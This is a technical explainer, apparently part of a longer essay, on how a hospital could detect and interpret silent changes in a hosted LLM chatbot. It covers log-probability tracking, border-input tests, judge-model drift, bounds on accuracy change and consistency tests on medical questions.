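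The first two intervals overlap widely, so the best-supported difference between log probabilities and algebra accuracy is their cost. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of change. If an AUC of 0.9 counts as good detection, log probabilities could detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while algebra accuracy needed one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed one in two. All three signals were poor at detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step. All three signals may therefore miss a small update that a vendor makes with LoRA.

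The yearly costs use the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and assume only one response to each prompt per hour, but each test needs ten. An operator on this budget must therefore wait ten hours after a change before all the responses in a test come from the new version. Collecting ten responses to each prompt every hour would cost ten times as much, which is only $1.40 a year for log probabilities but $3,320 for the algebra questions. DailyBench, a similar project that ran a scored benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

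The algebra signal also depends on an answer key, because it measures the change in accuracy on each question. An operator could do without the key by recording how often the model chooses A, B, C or D on each question and comparing those shares with the baseline. This would reveal some changes that accuracy misses. For example, if the correct answer is B and the model switches from always choosing A to always choosing C, its accuracy stays at zero. The TinyChange comparison did not include this version, so its AUC is unknown.

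### What happened on live endpoints

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also reports a field survey in which the researchers sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They did not know what the providers had changed, so they set a strict rule for alerts. Every hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24, and they counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. When S is 1.0, a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. This rule is much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest, and a sudden change takes a full day to affect S fully.

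The survey found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint-year. It found none in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI and nine in 4.1 endpoint-years at Fireworks. All but three of the 37 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download a fixed copy of the weights.

No provider confirmed a change. When the researchers asked some of them about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The true rate could be lower than 0.86 if some alerts were mistaken, or higher because the rule ignored small shifts. At least one suspected change was probably trivial. On a model hosted by Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the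 software that converts between text and tokens.

Access is the method's main weakness. When the researchers tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 710 responded, but only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Access can also disappear without notice. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, so the one-token request stopped working on that route.

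### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most operators will have to work with text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents B3IT, a method that needs only text and is nearly as sensitive as methods that use log probabilities. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens are nearly tied.

Suppose "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, and a small update moves them to 0.51 and 0.49. At temperature 1, this shift is almost impossible to see in a handful of answers. At temperature 0.01, the serving software raises each probability to the power 100 before rescaling, so "yes" jumps from 0.5 to 0.98. If the update had moved "yes" from 0.90 to 0.89, the model at this temperature would answer "yes" almost every time before and after the update.

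To see why this holds in general, let g be the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature T, the first token has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

A small change in g changes p by p(1 − p)/T times as much, and a single answer has variance p(1 − p), so the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p(1 − p)/T². As T approaches zero, this expression grows without limit if the tokens are tied, since it then equals 1/(4T²). With any gap between the tokens, it falls to zero because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T².

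Exact ties should be extremely rare, but the researchers found many prompts that behaved as if tied, which they attribute to rounding and variation between runs on the server. To find such prompts, an operator sends many one-token inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The operator then collects 50 baseline answers to each of five of these border inputs, and later collects three new answers to each and compares them with the baseline.

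On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Its AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing, this time at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Its score of 0.670 in the first comparison may therefore be partly due to the settings, although the models and variants also differed between the two comparisons.

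Border inputs are more widely available than log probabilities. The researchers found at least one on 73% of 131 endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each. The figure rose to 78% when they tried 2,000 prompts and included models that have to write out some reasoning before they answer. But an operator has to choose the prompts separately for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. The operator may therefore have to search again after every alert.

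In a live trial, the researchers queried 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight changes. They counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days, which reduces false alarms but delays the alert. One of the eight matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. None of the 37 suspected changes in the earlier survey has outside evidence this strong. If all 53 endpoints were monitored throughout, the rate is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but eight changes in 23 days give only a rough estimate.

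### Whole-model swaps and internal measures

An operator who only wants to know whether a vendor has swapped the entire model can use a cruder signal. The relay-auditing test by Miao and colleagues compares how often a model picks each option from a short list, much like the version of the algebra test without an answer key. They estimate that one audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. Weekly audits would cost at most $2.50 a year, but hourly ones could cost $420. When they collected 10 answers to each of the five questions instead of 50, about 98% of decisions were still correct for DeepSeek Flash and 92% for GLM-5.3. These figures are not comparable with the TinyChange results, because replacing a model is a much larger change than a few steps of fine-tuning.

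The test can also suggest which model has replaced the original. In simulations where the substitute was one of 15 known candidates, Miao and colleagues identified it 98% of the time with five answers per question. A hospital could use this to check whether a vendor has reverted to an older version, if it had stored that version's answers.

Changing the instructions or settings triggers the test more often for some models than for others. Miao and colleagues tried 26 such changes without replacing the model. When they asked DeepSeek Flash for direct answers or a particular output format, at least 99% of the audits raised an alert. Alerts were less common for Claude Sonnet 5.5, where at least 69% of audits raised none under each minor change. These alerts are false alarms for someone investigating a dishonest reseller, but not for a hospital that wants to know about any change.

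None of these signals shows whether a change is for the worse. Engineers who can see inside a model sometimes use rank measures for this purpose. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A rank measure estimates how many independent directions these hidden states spread over. If pₖ is the share of the spread that lies along direction k, then

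rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ),

which equals 100 when the spread is even over 100 directions and 1 when it lies along only one. In image models, a falling rank often accompanies damage, and many engineers read it the same way in language models.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) shows that rank can rise as a model gets worse. Wang trained a small language model repeatedly on the same eight examples. Its loss on unseen text, which measures how badly it predicts each next token, reached 4.43, compared with 2.53 after healthy training. Yet one rank measure was 878, compared with 813 in the healthy model, and another was almost twice as high. An operator who took a high rank as a sign of health would have picked the worst model as the best. When Wang instead damaged the model with an excessive learning rate, the first measure fell.

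He then monitored five internal measures for changes in either direction. They raised an alert within 60 training steps in all nine damaged runs, but they beat a simple check of the loss in only one. They also raised false alarms on all three healthy runs. The loss was the better signal, and it needs no answer key because the text itself supplies each next word. But a model can predict text well and still give unsafe advice. A hospital using a hosted model also cannot see its hidden states, and it cannot compute the loss on a chosen text if the endpoint returns only the most likely candidates for a new token.

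### How many alarms are real

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when real changes are rare. Let c be the number of real changes a year, w the probability of detecting each one, n the number of tests a year and f the false-alarm rate per test. If each detected change raises one alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

c · w / (c · w + n · f).

A hospital that tests hourly with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can expect about 8.8 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.001). At the survey's rate of 0.86 changes a year, even if the hospital detected every change, only about 9% of its alarms would be real (0.86 / (0.86 + 8.76)). At the B3IT trial's rate of 2.4 changes a year, that share would be about 21%.

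Testing less often can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. One test a day at the same false-alarm rate gives about 0.4 false alarms a year, so up to 70% of alarms could be real, but detecting a change could take up to a day longer. For 50% of alarms to be real with hourly tests, the hospital would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. Real changes may also be harmless. If one change in five made the answers worse, fewer than 2% of the alarms from hourly testing at a 0.1% false-alarm rate would reflect worse answers.

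Poor methods can produce far more false alarms than their nominal rate suggests. A common way to monitor a judge model is to re-test a rolling window of scores at the 5% level after each new observation. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Small samples can also cause false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several data drift detectors daily over 30 days in which the data did not drift. The population stability index raised an alarm on nearly every day when a batch held fewer than 200 samples. For three other detectors, a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced the false alarms but also made real drift harder to detect.

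### A cheap alarm followed by fuller questions

The most sensitive signal in these comparisons is the least useful for judging what a change means clinically. If the response to "x" shifts, something behind the endpoint has probably changed, but the hospital can't infer from this what the chatbot now tells a patient with a swollen calf. Questions about calves, wounds and medicines test the clinical advice more directly, but they need longer answers and someone to read them.

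Using the two in sequence makes sense. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends its own method as a first alarm that triggers a deeper investigation. The hospital would run an hourly check with log probabilities or border inputs. If the check raised an alarm, the chatbot would answer the full list of stored medical questions. Staff would then compare these answers with the baseline and send the ones that differ to a clinician.

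The second stage also removes most of the false alarms. Suppose it has a 5% false-alarm rate, detects 80% of real changes, and uses fresh answers and its own baseline so that its errors are independent of the first stage's. False alarms would fall from 8.8 to about 0.4 a year, and detected real changes from 0.86 to about 0.7. Roughly 60% of the confirmed alarms would then be real, compared with 9% before, but the hospital would miss one in five of the real changes that the first stage flagged.

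Asking 100 questions 20 times each takes 2,000 requests. Doing this every hour would take 17.5 million requests a year, whereas doing it only after an alarm would take roughly 20,000 if there were about ten alarms a year.

Li tested a more gradual version of this design on two datasets, with a simulated decline in quality. A cheap judge model scores every output, and an expensive one scores a sample that grows as evidence of a decline builds up. If W is the accumulated evidence, h the threshold for an alarm and π₀ the minimum sampling rate, the expensive judge sees each output with probability

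π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) · min(W/h, 1).

This method detected the decline more slowly than using the expensive judge on everything, but at 21% to 28% of the cost. Li also found that a mild decline confined to one topic did not show up in the average over all topics at any budget he tried, while separate tests for each topic detected it. The hospital should therefore analyse its results for wounds, medicines and urgent symptoms separately in the second stage.

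The second stage should not run only when an alarm goes off, because an hourly check of the vendor's endpoint cannot detect edits to the hospital's own prompt or document store and may miss a small LoRA update. The hospital should also run the full list after each of its own edits and on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly. Monthly runs would add 24,000 requests a year.

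## Telling a worse answer from a different one

Suppose the hospital puts 200 multiple-choice questions to its chatbot and finds that 12 of the answers differ from the baseline. Staff may conclude that the chatbot has got worse, but for that to follow, all of these claims have to be true:

1. The answers differ by more than repeated runs of an unchanged system would.
2. The questions, the settings and the way staff read the answers stayed the same, so the difference comes from the system.
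3. The new answers are worse than the old ones on balance.
4. The stored questions resemble what patients ask, so the chatbot has also got worse in use.

Comparing answers with the baseline cannot show whether the vendor has corrected 12 mistakes or introduced them, even if statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation and good records show that the questions and settings stayed the same. Even a real decline on the question set may mean little if the set is unbalanced. Both problems came up in the best-known study of a changing language model.

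### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would get full marks on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" would get none, although neither can do the mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all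 four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

They explained this by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and happens only once. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly, and affects which capabilities the model displays for a given prompt. An update can therefore change the answers greatly while leaving the capabilities mostly intact.

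Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the study to include composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy was 84% in March and 51% in June. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always answered "composite" would score 50%, so the June result fits the objection well, but the March result is far better than guessing. The choice of composite numbers probably explains the March result. The revised study's examples include 16,450, which is even, and 9,175, which ends in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 so that the last digit could not reveal the answer. The March version seems to have recognised easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest. If so, the June version really was worse on the easy numbers, though by much less than the original figures suggested.

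Another task in the revised study separates behaviour from capability more clearly. GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in a given interval, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced with the sum of their squared digits. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with an instruction to think step by step, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without one. The June version had largely stopped writing out the steps when asked to. That may not be a loss of capability, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this distinction doesn't help a user whose product depended on the old prompt.

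Whether a change counts as a degradation also depends on what the system is for. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave 50 programming problems to two versions of GPT-4 and asked for code only. The share of answers that ran and passed without editing fell from 52% for the earlier version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version's share was 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The June version was therefore worse for software that runs the output directly but better for a programmer who copies out the code. In an opinion survey, the share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so measuring accuracy cannot show whether that was an improvement.

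### How far accuracy can have moved

The hospital's 12 changed answers do limit how much worse the chatbot can have become on the stored questions. Assume that each question has one correct option and that it has stayed the same (a revised guideline would break this assumption). Of n questions, let b be the number whose answer went from right to wrong, m the number that went from wrong to right, and o the number that went from one wrong option to another. The share of changed answers is

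d = (b + m + o) / n,

and accuracy has moved from A₀ to A₁, where A₁ − A₀ = (m − b) / n. The difference between m and b can't be larger than the total number of changes, so

|A₁ − A₀| ≤ d.

Because 12 of the 200 answers changed, accuracy on the set has moved by at most 6 percentage points, up or down. If the chatbot scored 90% at baseline, it now scores between 84% and 96%. The hospital can calculate this limit without knowing any of the correct answers.

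Accuracy often changes much less than the share of changed answers would allow. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed after an update and its accuracy fell by about 4.5 points. GPT-3.5 changed 27.9% of its answers, but its accuracy changed by less than one point. An operator who ranked the two updates by the number of changed answers would have wrongly judged GPT-3.5's to be the more harmful.

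A changed answer also reveals at least one error, because two different options cannot both be right. The share of answers that change therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two versions' error rates, a bound that *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states for classifiers. The hospital's 12 changes imply at least 12 errors across the two sets of answers, so at least one version made six or more. Matching answers don't show whether either version was wrong, because both can make the same mistake. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%.

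If answers changed at random, a good system would almost always get worse. A right answer that changes becomes wrong, but a wrong answer to a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right when it changes. At 90% accuracy, 12 random changes would spoil 10.8 answers on average and correct 0.4, a loss of 5.2 points. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which describes this asymmetry, found that real changes are usually more balanced. Compressing a language model typically changed its accuracy by 2% or less, even though 5% or more of its answers could change. This may be because answers change most easily when two options are nearly tied, and models are often already wrong on those questions.

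*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, treats accuracy as a weaker signal than the number of changed answers. It also reruns the uncompressed model to count how many answers change without compression.

### When answers vary between runs

A chatbot that answers "yes" 90% of the time has no single answer to compare, but the bound carries over if the hospital compares probabilities instead. For each question x, define the total variation distance

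D(x) = ½ · Σₐ |S₁(a | x) − S₀(a | x)|,

where S₀ and S₁ are the answer probabilities at baseline and now. D(x) is the most that the probability of any answer, or of any group of answers, can have moved. That includes the correct answer, whatever it is, so

|A₁ − A₀| ≤ (1/n) · Σₓ D(x).

If the system always gives the same answer to a question, D(x) is 0 or 1 and the average is d. The bound also covers questions with several acceptable answers, because it holds for groups.

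If the share of "yes" answers to the calf question falls from 90% to 55%, D is 0.35. If the answers to the other 199 questions stay the same, the accuracy of the whole set changes by only 0.175 percentage points. The average, like the summed distances, can therefore hide a serious change on one question.

The hospital has to estimate D from samples, and estimates from small samples are too high on average. If the true share of "yes" stays at 90% and the hospital collects twenty answers on each date, the estimated distance averages about 0.07, which gives a calculated bound of about 7 points. This error is on the safe side, because on average the estimate is never smaller than the true distance.

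Comparing one answer from each date exaggerates the change further. A chatbot that answers "yes" 90% of the time will give different answers in 18% of such pairs even if it hasn't changed. An operator should therefore first measure how often the same version gives different answers to the same question. In the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

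### Finding the direction

Somebody has to judge whether the new answers are worse, but the hospital can avoid writing 200 reference answers by asking clinicians to review only the questions whose answers changed. Unchanged answers can't affect the difference in accuracy, although they may still be wrong.

The review should be blind. A clinician sees the March and June replies to the same question in random order, without dates, and chooses the better one or declares a tie. If the clinician knew which reply came from the new version, suspicion of the update could affect the choice. Blinding is imperfect when the new version writes in a recognisably different style.

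Suppose the clinician prefers the March reply in ten of the 12 pairs and the June reply in two. If the preferred reply is correct and the other is wrong in every pair, accuracy on the list has fallen by 8 answers in 200, or 4 percentage points. It is less certain that accuracy has also fallen on similar questions outside the list. If either version were equally likely to win each pair, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.9% of the time, and one at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 14.6% of the time. Twelve pairs can therefore give convincing evidence only if the clinician prefers the same version in nearly all of them.

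If the question list is long, clinicians may need to review only a sample of the changed answers. If 600 of 10,000 answers changed and they review 100 of those, the standard error of the estimated change in accuracy is at most 0.06/√100, or 0.6 percentage points. To get the same precision by sampling pairs of old and new answers from the whole list, they might need to review nearly 1,700 pairs, most of them unchanged.

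Software that could pick out the changes most likely to be harmful would save more work. A right answer that becomes wrong after an update is called a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available when a model answers could predict these flips in three kinds of task, and found none that worked universally. The hospital could still put the questions with the most serious consequences first, since that order depends on the questions and not on the model.

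Almost every free-text reply will be worded differently, so someone must first decide which replies differ in substance, for instance by recording whether each one advises same-day care. Preferring one reply to another also doesn't show whether either is acceptable. If both tell a patient with a swollen calf to stay at home, a reviewer may still prefer one because it is more polite, so reviewers need a way to mark both as unsafe.

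### When the judge changes

An operator who can't spare clinicians may use a judge model to compare the answers. The judge can change just as the chatbot can, and that could affect the comparison.

Suppose a judge model gave the March replies an average of 7.8 out of 10 in March and gives the June replies 7.1 in June. The drop could come from the chatbot or from the judge. Since the hospital has kept the March replies, it can have the June judge score them again. If they now get 7.0, the difference splits into two parts:

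7.1 − 7.8 = (7.1 − 7.0) + (7.0 − 7.8) = 0.1 − 0.8.

The change in the judge accounts for the whole drop, and by the current standard the chatbot's replies are slightly better than before. If the hospital had compared scores from different dates without rescoring, it would have blamed the vendor for a decline that never happened.

Small edits to a judge's instructions can have much larger effects than this. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight stored outputs under three versions of the judge's prompt. The average scores were 0.0, 8.0 and 10.0 out of 10. ChatGPT found that all eight outputs broke the required structure under the first prompt, but that none did under the later two. Eight outputs are far too few to show how common such jumps are, but they do support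 the paper's advice to hold the judge's prompt constant and never pool scores from different versions.

New versions of the judge model can be just as disruptive. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of the same scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points from the earlier to the later versions, whereas repeated runs of one version changed the verdict on at most five papers. Newer versions can also be more lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5.

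The correction depends on how the judge has changed. If a new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, recalibrating the scores is enough. If it ranks the answers in a different order, no conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, and the operator has to rescore everything. Zhang and Yang also found that one judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. They recommend withholding such a judge, and propose testing each new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it.

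The same upgrade can also work well with one prompt and badly with another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) replaced older models with newer ones as judges of search results, using two prompts. For nearly every model family, the new judge did worse than the old one in many more cases with one prompt than with the other.

Fewer examples may be enough to catch a shift in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined five version changes in LLM judges that score school essays. All five shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more stable but not as accurate as human scores. Sunkavalli also could not rely on keeping old versions, because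 one of the 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study.

The hospital can use its stored March replies as the fixed set. Those replies can't change, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. Determining whether the old or the new judge is closer to clinical opinion also requires human ratings of at least some replies.

Li uses such ratings in continuous monitoring. The current judge regularly rescores a set of human-labelled examples while it scores the live outputs. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes before the live scores trigger an alarm, or within a set period afterwards, the method attributes the alarm to the judge. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed an alarm to the monitored system.

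These results required 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five live outputs. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, the method was too slow. In a simulated case where only the judge had become harsher, it wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies. A hospital that uses too few anchors could reverse a good update.

### Dating a decline with change-point detection

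*Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (Wiese, 2026, PLOS ONE) combined fixed questions, human ratings and a judge model. Wiese put the same 240 prompts to three language-model services each week for ten weeks, collecting 7,200 responses. The prompts covered six areas, including factual questions, summaries, code and safety. Three trained people rated correctness from 0 to 5 without knowing which service had written the response.

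Because people had rated the answers, Wiese could look for a decline and not just a change. He used change-point detection, which divides a series of measurements into periods with different averages. Suppose the weekly mean ratings are 4.1, 4.0, 4.1, 4.0, 4.1, 3.4, 3.5, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.4. The squared deviations add up to 0.985 when measured from one average for all ten weeks, but to 0.024 when measured from separate averages for the first five and last five weeks.

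Extra divisions always fit the data at least as well, so the method charges a penalty for each one and minimises

total squared deviation + penalty × number of change points.

With a penalty of 0.1, dividing the series after week five is clearly worthwhile. A further division could save at most 0.024, so the method stops at one change point. Wiese used the PELT algorithm, which finds the best division without trying every possibility. He allowed at most three change points and required each period to last at least two weeks. The analysis therefore looks back over a series and is slower than a running alarm such as CUSUM, but it gives a date that staff can compare with their own edits and the vendor's notices.

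One service remained stable, another improved steadily, and the third had a change point in week 6. Its ratings were lowest in week 7, at 0.85 standard deviations below their earlier level. Its handling of policy-sensitive questions also became less consistent that week but had largely recovered by week 10, so part of the problem may have been temporary.

Wiese also compared the judge model's preferences with the human ratings. Judges often favour a reply because of its position, so each week he used 30 prompts with human ratings to estimate this bias. In the Bradley–Terry model he fitted, the log-odds that the judge prefers reply A, shown first, to reply B are

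θ_A − θ_B + β,

where θ measures the quality of each reply and β the advantage of coming first. If the judge picks the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time, β is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reply that wins 70% of the time when shown first has log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting β leaves 0.44, which corresponds to a win rate of about 61%.

This correction raised the judge's agreement with the human raters from about 0.38–0.52 to 0.59–0.68 on Kendall's τ, a measure of how similar two rankings are. If there were no ties, these values would mean that the judge and the raters ordered about 69% to 76% of pairs the same way before the correction and about 80% to 84% after it. Even the corrected judge would then order roughly one pair in five or six differently from the raters. That error rate may be acceptable for tracking a trend over hundreds of prompts, but it makes the judge a poor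 basis for deciding whether one piece of medical advice has become dangerous.

The study's main results depend on human ratings, and the judge needed a new set of them every week, so the study does not show that an operator can detect a decline without reference judgements. Wiese, the only author, does not name the three services, so other researchers cannot check the reported decline against what is known about a particular product. The week numbers are also inconsistent. The rater agreement table runs from week 3 to week 12, while the text describes ten weekly rounds, so "week 6" could be the fourth round or the sixth.

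Wiese also could not say why the third service declined. Its provider published no record of changes, so he treats any explanation as speculation. A hospital would face the same problem with its vendor, but it could at least send the stored questions directly to the endpoint. If those answers stayed the same while the chatbot's replies got worse, the staff would have good reason to check the hospital's own prompt and document store.

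## What consistent answers say about correctness

Clinicians need time to judge changed answers, so a hospital would welcome a warning that it can calculate from the answers alone. Inconsistent answers can provide one. If the chatbot tells one patient with a swollen calf to come in today and tells another with the same complaint to rest at home, the hospital doesn't need a reference answer to know that at least one of them has received bad advice. Consistent advice is not necessarily correct, however, and tests on medical questions show that chatbots commonly give the same wrong answer every time.

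### Kinds of consistency

Consistency tests differ in what the operator varies from one question to the next. Agreement between different systems is a closely related test.

| Kind | What the operator does | Medical example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Asks the same question again in the same words | "Does a swollen calf after an operation need same-day care?", ten times | Share of pairs of answers that agree |
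| Rewording consistency | Asks the question in other words with the same meaning | "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung) and "Does this X-ray show a pleural effusion?" | Flip rate, the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer |
| Option-order consistency | Shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question | The same four drugs for one patient, in a new order | Share of questions on which the system picks the same drug, whatever its letter |
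| Logical consistency | Asks linked questions whose answers constrain each other | "Does this patient need care today?" and "Can this patient safely wait a week?" | Share of linked questions without a contradiction |
| Agreement between systems | Puts the same question to different systems | Two vendors' chatbots answer a question about one drug interaction | Share of questions on which both give the same answer |

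Chance inflates some of these measures more than others. Two systems that guess at random agree on half of all yes/no questions but on only a quarter of four-option questions. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, correct for this with

adjusted agreement = (C − c) / (1 − c),

where C is the observed share of agreement and c the share that chance would produce. Agreement of 75% becomes 0.5 on yes/no questions and 0.67 on four-option questions.

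They used this scale to test logical consistency in ten language models. Each model first produced something with a stated property, then judged in a separate call whether its output had that property. Adjusted agreement averaged 0.89 when the models had given one valid example of a concept, but 0.60 when they had listed several. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes models that contradicted themselves even on simple questions, giving different dates for the same event, and a tendency to answer "before" more often than "after".

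A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. At temperature 0, a chatbot may nearly always repeat its advice about a "swollen calf" but change it when the patient writes "puffy lower leg".

### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Agreement is easy to count when the answers are letters or a plain yes or no. With free text, the operator has to group the replies by meaning first:

1. Collect, say, ten replies to the same question.
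2. Have a language model judge, for each pair of replies, whether each one implies the other.
3. Put replies that imply each other into one cluster.
4. Calculate the share p of replies in each cluster, and from these shares the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

H is zero when all the replies mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more clusters. If seven of ten replies about the calf advise same-day care, two advise waiting until tomorrow and one asks for more information, H is 0.80. An operator who compared exact wording would probably find ten different texts and get 2.30, the maximum for ten replies, even if all ten gave the same advice.

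Strict grouping can separate replies that a doctor would treat as the same, such as "Come in today" and "Come in today and bring your medicines", because the first does not imply the second. The hospital can avoid this by asking only whether each reply advises same-day care. The language model that does the grouping also makes mistakes, so someone should check a sample. In *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), a model matched free-text medical answers to the options of the original exam question, and human annotators agreed with it in 95.5% of 300 cases.

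Measures of textual similarity are a poor substitute for grouping answers by meaning. "You need to come in today" and "You don't need to come in today" have nearly identical wording but contradict each other.

### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction between two runs of one version proves an error just as a changed answer after an update does. If each question has one correct answer, a system's accuracy on question x therefore cannot exceed the probability of its most common answer:

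accuracy on x ≤ maxₐ S(a | x).

If the chatbot says "yes" to the calf question 55% of the time and "no" 45% of the time, at least 45% of its replies are wrong, whichever answer is correct. If the most common answer to each question on the hospital's list accounts for 92% of replies on average, the chatbot's accuracy on the list is at most 92%.

Small samples make the limit too high. If a chatbot is evenly split on a yes/no question and is asked ten times, it will give its more common answer 6.2 times on average, so the hospital would calculate a limit of about 62% instead of 50%. The limit also applies only when the replies conflict, and two replies that recommend different painkillers may both be acceptable.

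There is no matching lower limit, because the most common answer can be wrong every time.

Tests with exam questions show how many contradictions might go unnoticed in ordinary use. Cocchieri and colleagues gave 11 language models seven versions of each medical question. These were the original, an open-ended version, and five that each made one change: moving the correct option to position D, removing the option labels, using Roman numerals, asking for the three incorrect options, or replacing the correct option with a statement that none was right. The most reliable model, GPT-5-mini, answered 84.4% correctly on average across the versions. But it gave the same answer to all seven versions of only 62.8% of the questions, and all seven answers were correct for 58.0%. More than a third of the questions therefore produced at least one answer that was wrong or matched no single option, while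 roughly 5% got the same wrong answer every time. Further medical training did not reliably improve consistency, as two of the study's three medical models were less consistent than the general models they came from.

Requiring all seven answers to match is a strict test. If a system had an independent 95% chance of giving its usual answer to each version, all seven would match for only about 70% of the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once, and the reasoning models used settings that allow randomness, so some of the inconsistency may have come from chance rather than the format. An operator can check for this by also asking the original version seven times.

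Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested models on clinical exam questions that the models had already answered correctly, so nearly every changed answer was a mistake. They took the majority of five answers each time, which reduces random variation. When they shuffled the options, the larger models mostly kept their answers, but the small ones often changed theirs. The small models did better on true/false questions about the same material. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had the knowledge but relied on memorised answers in the multiple-choice format, though a preference for certain option positions could have a similar effect.

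All eight models did badly when the correct option was missing. Although they were told to flag such questions, most did so less than 40% of the time. The questions had been easy for several models, so the results may be worse on ordinary ones.

Removing the correct option requires an answer key, but a hospital without one can replace whichever option the system chose with "none of the above." If a chatbot picks drug B from four options, then picks drug C after staff replace B, its two answers conflict. The exception is a question that asks only for the best of several acceptable drugs.

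### Errors that repeat

The converse fails because agreement measures only how concentrated the answers are. If a system answers a yes/no question correctly with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

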